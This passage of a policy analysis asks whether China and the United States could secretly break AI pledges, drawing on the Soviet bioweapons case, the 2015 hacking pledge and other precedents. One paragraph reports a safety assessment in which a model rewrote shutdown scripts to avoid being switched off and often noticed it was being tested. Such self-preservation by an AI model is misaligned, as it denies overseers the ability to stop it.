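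In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), Jessica Chen Weiss argued that nationalist protests can make it harder for the Chinese government to back down, because protesters may turn on leaders who seem soft and stopping a protest is politically risky. Beijing can therefore show resolve by allowing protests or flexibility by preventing them. It allowed demonstrations in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it prevented demonstrations and negotiated.

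Nationalists of this kind would more readily punish Xi for making a concession to Washington than for cheating on one. If American officials accused China of a secret breach, censors could suppress the story or present it as a foreign smear. Weiss's mechanism works only when people already know and care about an event, which would almost never be true of a change to targeting software. Domestic audiences in China therefore add little to S, the penalty for a breach, and might even reduce it.

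### What outsiders can still see

China's commercial AI is unusually easy to inspect. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026) reports that most of the country's AI laboratories publish code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that one website has more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Foreign governments can download a model and test it, as the US government's CAISI did with GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly equal to the best American models of six months before. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, so China's AI industry is more open than America's in this respect.

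Companies reveal much less about their own safety work. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 of them had published safety test results specific to that model, and only nine had them by launch. The firms may have run tests in private. State testing doesn't provide the missing information, because CAICT found high risks in Chinese models but anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

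DeepSeek recently went further by paying Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, to test one of its models and giving up any veto over the findings. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of the relevant tests without added guardrails, and in 12 percent with them. Both figures are uncertain because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Still, a Chinese company let a Chinese tester publish an unwelcome result, which is evidence against the view that no such information gets out of China.

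Research papers and procurement notices give a partial view of China's military use of AI. Papers from PLA institutions discuss how commanders might use DeepSeek, and a notice can reveal that the PLA has bought an "auxiliary decision-support system". Neither would show whether an officer has to approve what the system recommends. Access is also getting worse. In 2023, CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, restricted foreign access, and police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Beijing is also considering tighter rules for the most capable open models.

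Chip purchases are some evidence of the scale of China's AI development. American export licences and company accounts give a rough count of legal sales, but smuggling makes that count a less reliable guide to the total. Nearly all the Chinese researchers whom Lawfare's contributors met complained that they were short of computing power. A huge secret training run would therefore draw on a scarce supply and might be noticeable, though none of the four pledges limits training.

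US agencies can sometimes detect hidden activity. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory describes how the developers spread billions of tokens (fragments of text) across proxies and shared accounts to avoid notice. They left evidence with American companies because they were using those companies' services, whereas a PLA command system would leave no such evidence.

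The advisory also shows that detection can be disputed. It says Moonshot used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot denies this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the dates make any real influence unlikely, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. The advisory also says DeepSeek was copying from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September of that year. Dating mistakes don't disprove the campaign, but they would give Beijing an easy reply if Washington made a similar accusation about a broken pledge.

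### Which pledges China could break unseen

The worked example used the same probability, 0.2, that China would be caught breaking any of its pledges. The true probability surely differs from pledge to pledge. For the promise to hold talks it is 1, because American officials will know if their Chinese counterparts don't attend.

For the incident channel, it might be around half. An AI agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked foreign servers would leave traces abroad, and if the model had open weights, foreign researchers could try to reproduce what it did. China could more easily conceal an accident that stayed inside its borders, especially one inside a military network. Washington also has the least need to hear about these incidents, with the important exception of a fault in a weapon or warning system.

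China could break the nuclear pledge with very little risk of exposure, perhaps below 10 percent. Independent researchers used satellite images in 2021 to find about 120 missile silos under construction near the city of Yumen, but no image shows whether a launch order needs a human decision. The pledge depends on the leadership's interest in keeping it, and the use of nuclear weapons is probably the last decision that Xi would hand to a machine. The Pentagon believes that China is moving toward launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads land. That would leave only minutes for a decision and make automation more tempting, especially in the systems that supply information to the people deciding.

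The Shenzhen pledge is the one China could break most easily and might most want to break. Commanders could let a drone unit choose and attack its own targets, few people would know, and in peacetime there might be nothing to observe. In a war, if American forces jammed the link between the drones and their operators and the drones kept attacking, the Americans could infer that no person was approving each strike. They still couldn't tell whether an officer had approved the operation before it began, which is all the looser reading of the pledge requires.

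## The biological weapons ban in an open and a closed state

The United States and the Soviet Union made the same promise, with almost no means of verifying it, when they signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972. The treaty, which took effect on March 26, 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Britain's draft had included verification and a ban on weapons research, but American and Soviet negotiators deleted both, according to CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland. Each side had to rely on the other's word and its own intelligence agencies, much as the United States and China do with the AI pledges.

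### How the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet Union's agreement to the ban was insincere from the start, because before signing it had already decided to expand the germ weapons work it had begun in 1928. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), which draws largely on interviews with former weapons scientists, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, had urged the leadership to use the new techniques of genetic engineering for weapons. Several former colleagues thought he cared little about weapons and mainly wanted influence and research money.

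Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian drug and vaccine organisation that the Soviet government set up in 1973. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on weapons under civilian cover, in Biopreparat and several ministries, alongside five military laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' profile *Biological Weapons* puts the peak workforce at 25,000 to 32,000.

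According to CISSM, Biopreparat kept its secret with layers of cover stories. Local people heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of it was civilian. Staff with more access heard that the rest was defensive. Officially, only people with the highest clearance knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the main virus institute, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. Many others must have guessed. But when the treaty took effect, the party newspaper *Pravda* reported it without printing the articles that say what it bans, so some scientists may not have known that their work broke it.

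The earlier example gave each Chinese insider a 0.1 percent chance of speaking. In the 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, only one senior scientist from the programme is known to have reached the West. That is 0.004 percent of the programme's 25,000 people, but if Vector's ratio held across the programme, only about 180 of them had the top clearance, and one in 180 is about 0.6 percent. The case is too uncertain to give a reliable rate, but it shows that a closed state can hide the purpose of a programme employing tens of thousands.

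### What Western intelligence suspected, and when

At first, American agencies knew very little about Soviet biological weapons. A 1970 interagency report described useful intelligence on their production and stockpiling as "nonexistent" (Koblentz, 2004, *Pathogens as Weapons*).

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the story came out. In October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a short report of a germ accident. As more details appeared, American analysts re-examined satellite images and intercepted signals that they had held since the spring without knowing they mattered, and found signs of roadblocks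 and decontamination trucks around Compound 19.

By about 1980 the CIA called the evidence that the accident involved a weapons agent circumstantial but "compelling". An interagency committee went further and saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme, according to the Office of the Historian's declassified *Intelligence Assessment*. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident involved weapons stocks but finding too little evidence of current production. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested formally six or seven times, and Moscow replied that the protests were harming the treaty and détente.

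The meat story remained credible to some people outside government for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, doubted the official American account and in 1988 called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". Caution was reasonable because investigators could not substantiate another American accusation, that Soviet allies were using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. The resulting study, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running downwind from the military base, and that livestock had died farther along the same line. Meselson now agreed that the spores had come from the base.

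The full scale of the Soviet programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. British and American intelligence then doubled their estimates of the number of Soviet germ warfare sites, according to Koblentz.

The length of the concealment depends on what counts as discovery.

| Event | Date | Years after signature | Years after the treaty took effect |
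|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper reports an accident | October 1979 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| The CIA finds the evidence compelling | About 1980 | 8 | 5 |
| Pasechnik defects | October 1989 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Russia's president admits the programme | February to May 1992 | 20 | 17 |

The United States therefore suspected a breach for almost ten years before it learned how large the breach was. If one case can serve as a rough guide, a wait of 17.5 years suggests about a 6 percent chance of discovery each year, compared with the 20 percent used in the earlier example of a repeated pledge.

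### How little discovery changed at first

The Soviet government kept lying after Pasechnik defected. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published Kremlin papers from the following months. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict years of denials, and the ministry backed down. The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in May. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, used talking points that still read "We have no biological weapons".

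The penalty was also mild. President George H. W. Bush did not raise the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev at their Malta summit in December 1989, and the protest the following May was private. CISSM concludes that Washington and London did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was negotiating over Germany and large arms cuts while losing control at home. In the compliance model, q had risen to nearly 1 but S stayed low.

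Gorbachev secretly ordered Biopreparat to halt its weapons research that May. According to Koblentz, its head, General Yury Kalinin, added a loophole to the order and then withheld the order from the institute directors. An order from Xi to keep an AI pledge could fail in the same way.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true, banned the programme in April and spoke about it publicly in May. American and British experts visited some sites over the next two years. The visits ended after Russian negotiators demanded matching access to American military laboratories overseas and long lists of agreed definitions. Russia's military institutes were still closed to outsiders in 2016, when Zilinskas noted that senior officials were again calling the Soviet programme defensive.

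### What stayed hidden in the United States

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins in February 1970, but the CIA did not fully comply. Since 1952 it had worked with army scientists at Fort Detrick, Maryland, on poisons and devices for covert operations, clearing only two or three of its officers at a time for the project. In 1970 a branch chief decided to keep about 11 grams of shellfish toxin because it had been so hard to extract.

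The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of Senate hearings on the case, contains conflicting accounts. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, recalled clear instructions to destroy the agency's stocks. Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of the toxin, said no such order had arrived, according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. Koblentz adds that federal, state and local agencies reviewed the Pentagon's plans for destroying its weapons, but nobody outside the CIA checked the CIA's plans.

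The toxin was discovered because a later director, William Colby, had repeatedly told staff to report questionable past activities. An officer outside the project did so in April 1975, and a search found the toxin in a storeroom on May 20. Colby told the White House and then Congress, and the committee held public hearings in September. The next year the Senate created a permanent committee to oversee intelligence, a reform prompted by many abuses besides the toxin.

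The CIA had disobeyed a presidential order for five years, but it had barely breached the convention. The convention had been in force for eight weeks when searchers found the toxin, and it gave members nine months to destroy their stocks.

A more serious question about American compliance arose on September 4, 2001, when the *New York Times* published *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001). The report, based mainly on interviews with officials, revealed three secret projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet that lacked a fuse. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment and run it with harmless substances. It also planned to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had described, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

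Government lawyers considered the bomblet project defensive and therefore legal. Other officials thought the treaty banned even a partial weapon, whatever its purpose, and one told colleagues that "a bomb is a bomb is a bomb". The Pentagon had not told the White House about the factory, and nobody had briefed President Bill Clinton on the projects. James Leonard, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, called the research "foolish, but not illegal".

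The Bush administration confirmed the work the same day and insisted that it complied with the treaty. A Russian official replied that creating a new anthrax strain would violate it, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001). No foreign government punished the United States. The September 11 attacks came a week later, and letters containing anthrax soon followed. The exposure had embarrassed the government, but Washington then expanded this kind of research, according to Tucker's *Biological Threat Assessment*.

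Both countries also misused the treaty's voluntary reporting system, under which members had agreed in 1986 to exchange annual declarations about relevant research. The Soviet Union declared only defensive work, and the United States left out its three secret projects, though the two omissions differed enormously in gravity. The AI incident channel also depends on each government choosing to report what it would rather hide.

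The detection gap was large. In the United States, 11 grams of toxin came to light after about five years, and the bomblet project, which began in 1997, came to light after about four. The outside world needed more than 17 years to learn the size of a Soviet programme that employed enough people to fill a town. This comparison covers only secrets that came out, so it may make the United States look more open than it was. Still, no evidence has emerged of an American offensive programme after 1969 on anything like the Soviet scale.

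American secrecy also helped keep mandatory declarations and inspections out of the treaty. In the summer of 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft agreement that would have added them. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to protect secret projects was a significant reason, though the Pentagon denied it.

### Whether Moscow believed that Washington had stopped

The United States made an unusual effort to show that it had disarmed. Reporters watched it destroy its stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer institutes. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas and a co-author, Milton Leitenberg, later interviewed scientists from the secret Soviet laboratories. The KGB had told all of them in briefings that the American programme continued. When Bush confronted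 Gorbachev about the Soviet programme, Gorbachev answered that he had heard the United States had one too.

American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. From about 1965 to mid-1971, it fed Moscow false information about American germ weapons through double agents, including Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer. After Nixon's announcement, this included a claim that a secret offensive programme had survived. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the deceivers were "a little too clever". But CISSM found no mention of the operation in the available Politburo papers, and none of the former insiders it drew on had heard of it.

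The most senior officials were probably not fooled. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and military intelligence saw enough raw reporting to know that the United States had stopped, though they may not have told anyone else. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities to win money for Soviet weapons, and the KGB briefings never included evidence. Lower-ranking scientists and planners could have sincerely believed the briefings. The papers that might settle what the leadership believed are still classified.

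The claim gave scientists a patriotic reason to do forbidden work, whether or not it was true. A Chinese general who wanted more autonomous drones could similarly tell Xi that the Pentagon was ignoring the Shenzhen pledge, and this would be hard to disprove because parts of American policy are classified.

### What the treaty cost the United States

The treaty itself required the United States to give up very little. Nixon had renounced germ weapons more than two years before the signing, partly because officials saw little military use for them, and the United States had already destroyed most of its stocks. In the earlier model, v was close to zero. Washington could have reversed its decision after it learned the scale of the Soviet programme, but it stayed in the treaty and did not rebuild its arsenal.

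The R Street Institute's account, that the treaty restrained honest states while the Soviet Union gained an advantage, is therefore only partly right. The Soviet Union did cheat on a huge scale, but it had decided to expand its programme before it signed, and the United States would probably have had no biological weapons even without a treaty. Nixon's decision to end the American programme may have done more harm than the treaty, since CISSM lists it as a reason for the Soviet expansion because it gave Moscow a chance at a "unilateral advantage".

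The size of that advantage is unclear. Soviet germ weapons could have killed enormous numbers of people, but CISSM reports that the means of delivering them were weak, that there were no stockpiles of genetically modified germs, and that nobody outside Russia knows how the military meant to use the weapons.

The 1972 convention brought some benefits despite Soviet cheating. Without it, Moscow could have called its stockpiles legal, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of germ weapons. The convention also gave Washington and London grounds to protest and demand access. But it may have made the Soviet programme even more secret. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet Union classified germ weapons more highly than nuclear ones because they were about to become illegal. Any larger harm to the United States would have to come from a lulling effect, in which the convention made it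 less watchful.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Germ weapons and military AI both use technology that also has civilian uses, so the wording of a promise to limit them is very important. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and the same image-recognition software can sort photographs or pick targets. The 1972 treaty permits or bans germs according to their purpose, which left room for American legal arguments and Soviet cover stories. The words "major" and "involved" in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen pledge leave at least as much room.

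Biological weapons and military AI are also both hard to detect from outside, and AI may be harder. American satellites recorded signs of trouble at Compound 19 only because spores had escaped, and software that lets a drone choose its own targets releases nothing into the air. Biological evidence can also last for years. Tissue from the victims still showed that they had inhaled anthrax thirteen years after the outbreak, whereas an operator can change a setting in a weapon's software and erase the record within minutes.

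The comparison fails for the development of the most capable AI models, which requires many thousands of specialised chips and data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and investigators can trace some of the chips. Companies then sell or publish their models, so foreigners can test them, which they could not do with Soviet plague samples. These differences would make a limit on development easier to check than the germ weapons ban. They would help little in checking the four AI pledges, because an army can run a finished model on far less hardware, and testing a public release does not show outsiders what commanders let the model decide.

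Sverdlovsk also weakens one of the supporters' main arguments, that a government will keep humans in control because its own software could harm it. The 1979 accident killed dozens of Soviet citizens, and Soviet leaders, who did not live downwind, responded by moving anthrax production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Scientists there produced a strain three times as lethal, in a plant with an estimated capacity of 300 tons of spores in 220 days. Leaders should have a stronger self-interested reason to keep the nuclear pledge, since a mistaken launch could kill them. They have less reason to keep humans in control of a drone unit whose mistakes would mostly harm soldiers and foreigners.

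## How the United States and China have kept other pledges

The Soviet Union's conduct under one treaty is weak evidence about China, which has its own record of promises to the United States. The United States also has a record of promises to China, and the two governments give different accounts of it.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for the AI pledges dates from September 25, 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. Like the AI pledges, this was a political commitment about one narrow activity, and it came with a hotline and regular talks between ministers. It did not cover other spying, so each country's agencies could still break into the other's military networks.

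The pledge required much more of China than of the United States. Washington had long said it spied for national security and did not pass stolen secrets to American companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing. Chinese hackers had been stealing designs and business plans from Western companies for years. In the earlier model, v was close to zero for the United States and high for China, the opposite of the imbalance that critics of the AI pledges fear.

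Hacking fell between 2014 and 2016. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, covers about three and a half years of activity by 72 groups that the company linked to China. The groups broke into 262 networks, 182 of them American. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers quoted in Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) concluded that Beijing appeared to be keeping its word.

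The pledge seems to have played a smaller role, because hacking began to decline in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. Von Stein found the same pattern at the International Monetary Fund, where countries began behaving well years before they signed.

FireEye points to other causes. Xi was centralising the PLA's hacking units and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends. A 2013 report by the company had exposed one of those units, and other disclosures followed. The US Justice Department also indicted five PLA officers in May 2014, and a week before Xi's visit Obama told business leaders that the government was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship. Xi may have made the promise mainly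 to avoid sanctions, in which case much of the credit should go to the threat of sanctions.

The counts may also exaggerate the fall in attacks. The attacks FireEye could see depended partly on who its customers were, and MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that many observers thought the hackers had simply become quieter. In the article, Greg Austin of the EastWest Institute suggested that China had moved from "vacuum cleaner" espionage to more selective theft. Hackers looking for a technology with military uses had often also taken a company's pricing data, which made some security spying look commercial.

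American officials later concluded that commercial theft had continued. In 2017 prosecutors charged three people from a Chinese security firm with stealing files on satellite navigation from the American company Trimble, beginning in December 2015, less than three months after the pledge. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft, and the pledge covers only theft that a government conducts or knowingly supports. FireEye had warned that navigation technology was a grey area because it could have military or commercial uses. In November 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still conducting and supporting commercial theft. The next month prosecutors charged two hackers with working with China's Ministry of State Security in a campaign against dozens of companies. Beijing denied the accusations.

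The pledge still deserves some credit. China publicly accepted a distinction between stealing for companies and spying for the state, and the United States gained a specific promise to cite in its accusations. The pledge may also have prolonged a decline in hacking that had other causes, but that effect can't be measured because nobody knows how much hacking there would have been without the pledge. The pledge was probably worth making by the earlier test, since the United States gave up almost nothing.

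Breaches of this pledge were also easier to find than breaches of the AI pledges would be. The victims of commercial hacking are outside China, have the evidence on their own servers and can hire a firm like FireEye to examine it.

### Two promises that outsiders could check

In January 2020 China signed the Phase One trade agreement with the Trump administration, making an unusually precise promise to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. Inside U.S. Trade's *Bown* breaks this down into an extra $76.7 billion in 2020 and $123.3 billion in 2021.

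China bought none of the extra $200 billion it had promised to buy under its trade agreement with the United States. It bought $288.8 billion of the $502.4 billion it had promised to buy in total, or 57 percent, according to The Wire China's *Bury the U.S.-China Trade Agreement* (2022). Two years of purchases at the 2017 level would have totaled $302.4 billion, almost $14 billion more than China bought.

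This shortfall doesn't prove bad faith. Chad Bown (2022), in *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*, notes that a pandemic and a recession struck after the signing, and concludes that governments should not make deals that cannot survive such shocks. Secrecy can't explain the failure either, because both countries publish trade statistics. The chance of discovery, q, was therefore 1, but the penalty, S, was close to zero. The Biden administration kept the existing tariffs but added none for the shortfall, and Washington opened a formal investigation only in October 2025, almost four years after the deadline.

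Xi made the other checkable promise at a White House press conference with Obama. The transcript is in USC US-China Institute's *Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, Joint Press Conference, September 25, 2015* (2015). China was building runways on reefs in the Spratly Islands, which several of its neighbours also claim. Xi said China "does not intend to pursue militarization" of the islands and that the construction did not target any country, as Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015) reported the same day.

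Analysts immediately argued over what Xi meant. The next month, China's foreign ministry said that there was no such thing as China "militarizing" the islands (Tiezzi, 2015). On that view, China could install weapons and call them defensive. In August 2016, The New York Times' *New Photos Cast Doubt on China's Vow Not to Militarize Disputed Islands* described photographs of aircraft hangars on the reefs. When an American think tank found anti-aircraft guns there in December, China's defence ministry compared them to a slingshot kept ready for someone making threats at the front door. The State Department later accused China of installing anti-ship cruise missiles and expanding its military radar, according to VOVWORLD's *US criticizes China for breaking promises in East Sea*.

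Xi had said China did not intend to pursue "militarization", but by any ordinary meaning of the word, it did. Satellites made this easy to see, but the penalty was again light. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise. Beijing could also argue that Xi had described an intention, made no promise about the future and never defined "militarization", a weakness the Shenzhen understanding shares.

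### Nuclear and missile exports

China's record on exports of nuclear technology is much better. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) traces two decades of American pressure on China to stop helping other countries build nuclear weapons and missiles. Evan Medeiros, who later worked on Asia policy in Obama's White House, spent ten months in Beijing in 2000 and spoke to Chinese officials, officers and scholars.

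In the early 1980s China rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory. Chinese companies sold nuclear equipment abroad without international safeguards, and China directly helped Pakistan's weapons programme. China joined the treaty in 1992 and at first complied unevenly. American intelligence found that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for machines that enrich uranium. After Washington threatened sanctions, China promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities without safeguards. It then issued public export controls and agreed not to begin new nuclear cooperation with Iran, which the treaty did not require. Medeiros found that by the early 2000s China's nuclear exports were few and under safeguards.

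China's record on missiles was worse. It made narrow and ambiguous promises in 1988 and 1989, then agreed under American sanctions to follow the basic rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of supplier countries. China stopped selling complete missiles to most customers but interpreted its promises narrowly and kept supplying parts and technology to Pakistan and Iran.

Medeiros explains the difference mainly by whether Chinese officials accepted the underlying rule. They came to believe that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened China too. Few of them believed that missiles were a special danger, and they regarded their missile promises as favours to Washington that depended on the state of relations. China's foreign policy interests and the government's ability to enforce its own rules also mattered. Chinese companies sometimes continued deals with Pakistan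 and Iran without official approval, so China could break a promise even when its government had not decided to do so.

The AI pledges resemble the missile promises because China made both to the United States in bilateral talks, without a treaty. But the AI pledges may be closer to the nuclear case in one respect, which is that China's leaders, though perhaps not its commanders, have their own reasons to want human control of AI. Even so, China's nuclear record took about 15 years of steady pressure to improve.

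According to Medeiros, American diplomacy helped most when it sped up changes that had already begun in China. In a few cases Washington forced Beijing to make promises it had initially resisted, and these tended to be the hardest to sustain. American scientists and foundations also helped train the Chinese specialists who later wrote and carried out the export rules. This benefit came slowly and would not show up in a count of kept promises.

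### Leaving in the open

Most of the American failures that China cites were public. Since 2001 the United States has left five major agreements, one of them twice.

| Agreement | Announcement | Exit | Main American reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | December 2001 | June 2002 | It blocked defences against new missile threats |
| Iran nuclear deal | May 2018 | Immediate, with sanctions back by November | The limits were too weak and too short |
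| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | February 2019 | August 2019 | Russia had built a banned missile |
| Open Skies Treaty | May 2020 | November 2020 | Russia was restricting observation flights |
| Paris Agreement on climate | June 2017 | November 2020, rejoined February 2021 | It placed an unfair burden on the economy |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | January 2025 | January 2026 | Much the same |

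The ABM, INF, Open Skies and Paris agreements all let members leave after giving notice, and the United States gave it. Russia had six months to prepare for the end of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union, by contrast, hid its germ weapons programme, which breached the biological weapons ban, for most of two decades. When a country withdraws openly, both sides are freed at about the same time, so neither is left restrained by a promise that its rival has secretly broken.

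The U.S. exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties were also responses to Russian conduct. NATO agreed that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. But only 16 days after leaving that treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched missile that it would have banned. American officials had also complained for years that the treaty restrained the United States while China, which never joined, built hundreds of such missiles.

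The Iran deal is the hardest case for Washington to defend. It is also the closest in legal form to the AI pledges, because the State Department regarded it as a political commitment. Iran had shipped out most of its enriched uranium and dismantled about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, and international inspectors had repeatedly reported that it was within the deal's limits. The United States then stopped providing the sanctions relief it had promised, without using the deal's procedure for disputes. It did so openly, but Iran could not quickly recover what it had given up.

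Advance notice protects a partner only if both sides can resume what they had stopped. Resuming would usually be easy under the AI pledges, since an army can change its approval rules faster than it can rebuild centrifuges. But none of the four pledges has a published exit clause. A U.S. president could stop observing the Shenzhen understanding without telling Xi, and China might be unable to tell whether the United States had left the pledge or was secretly breaking it.

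### Why Beijing doubts American promises

Chinese officials often treat a lawful American exit from an agreement as a broken promise. When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, foreign ministry spokesperson Hua Chunying said that Washington was ignoring its international commitments and wanted to be free to seek a military advantage. The complaint was partly self-interested, because the treaty had limited American missiles but not Chinese ones. But a government deciding what to give up for an American promise has to estimate how long the promise will last, and whether an exit would be legal has little bearing on that. If each new president had a one-in-three chance of dropping a pledge, the pledge would have about a 30 percent chance of surviving three changes of president.

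The end of the ABM Treaty affected China's compliance with its own pledges, even though China was not a party to the treaty. Chinese strategists feared that American missile defences could cancel out China's small nuclear force. Medeiros found that American missile defence plans led China to reverse some of its missile export commitments and lose interest in new arms control proposals. These steps may have been a bargaining tactic or a protest. They came before and around the time of the American withdrawal, so the prospect of a lawful exit was enough to weaken cooperation.

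An older dispute concerns a joint communiqué of August 1982, in which the United States said that it "intends gradually to reduce its sale of arms to Taiwan". Ten years later President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters. Washington maintains that its statement depended on China's peaceful approach to the island, while Beijing believes the United States broke a commitment. Medeiros attributes China's poor compliance on missile exports partly to this dispute. Xi also used the verb "intend" in his statement about the Spratlys, and each government has held the other to a stated intention while reading its own more loosely.

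In May 2025 the two governments agreed in Geneva to suspend most of their new tariffs. Before the end of the month, Trump accused China of violating the deal. China's commerce ministry replied on June 2 that the United States had undermined it by issuing new guidance against the use of Chinese AI chips, halting sales of chip design software and announcing that it would revoke Chinese students' visas. The Geneva joint statement mentioned none of these subjects, so China was accusing the United States of breaking an understanding that was not in the text. The same could easily happen with AI pledges that have no agreed text at all.

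Chinese officials also suspect that Washington uses talk of AI safety to slow China down. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that obstruct other countries' AI development. After the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024, China said in its summary that its delegation had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. These statements are partly for show, but the suspicion has some basis because some American supporters of talks, such as McGuire, also want to widen the American lead.

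When the US Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999, Fan Jishe of the Institute of American Studies in Beijing blamed partisan infighting and the Clinton administration's poor preparation rather than a deliberate plan, in an article that Medeiros cites. His explanation gives China no more reason to expect the next American promise to last than hostility would.

### Whether democracies keep their promises better

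The critics' charge implies that democracies keep agreements and autocracies break them. Political scientists have tested a similar claim using military alliances, because a war shows whether a state keeps its promises.

Brett Ashley Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) examined alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1944. Democracies were less likely than other states to violate their commitments. Major powers were more likely to violate them, apparently because they could better withstand the consequences. States whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed were also more likely to do so. The finding on democracies supports the critics, but the finding on major powers applies to both the United States and China.

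Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). They studied whether states came to the aid of allies in a conflict and found that democracies were less likely to do so. They argue that this is because elections bring in leaders with different priorities, and because voters may punish a leader for honouring a burdensome promise as well as for breaking one.

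The studies differ partly because they measure different things. Leeds compared what states did with what their treaties required. By that measure, a state that promised only to consult its ally, and did so but stayed out of the war, kept its word. Someone who counts interventions would conclude that it failed to help. An influential 1980 study found that allies honoured their commitments in only 27 percent of cases. Twenty years later, Leeds and two colleagues checked the specific terms of each treaty and found that the figure was about 75 percent.

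Democracies may also keep more promises because they promise less. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds studied alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that alliances among democracies were more likely to require consultation than active help in a war. They argue that democratic leaders expect serious consequences for a violation and so choose terms they can keep. This is the selection problem that Downs and his co-authors described, and it fits American behaviour on the AI pledges, where Washington resisted broader commitments and accepted vague ones.

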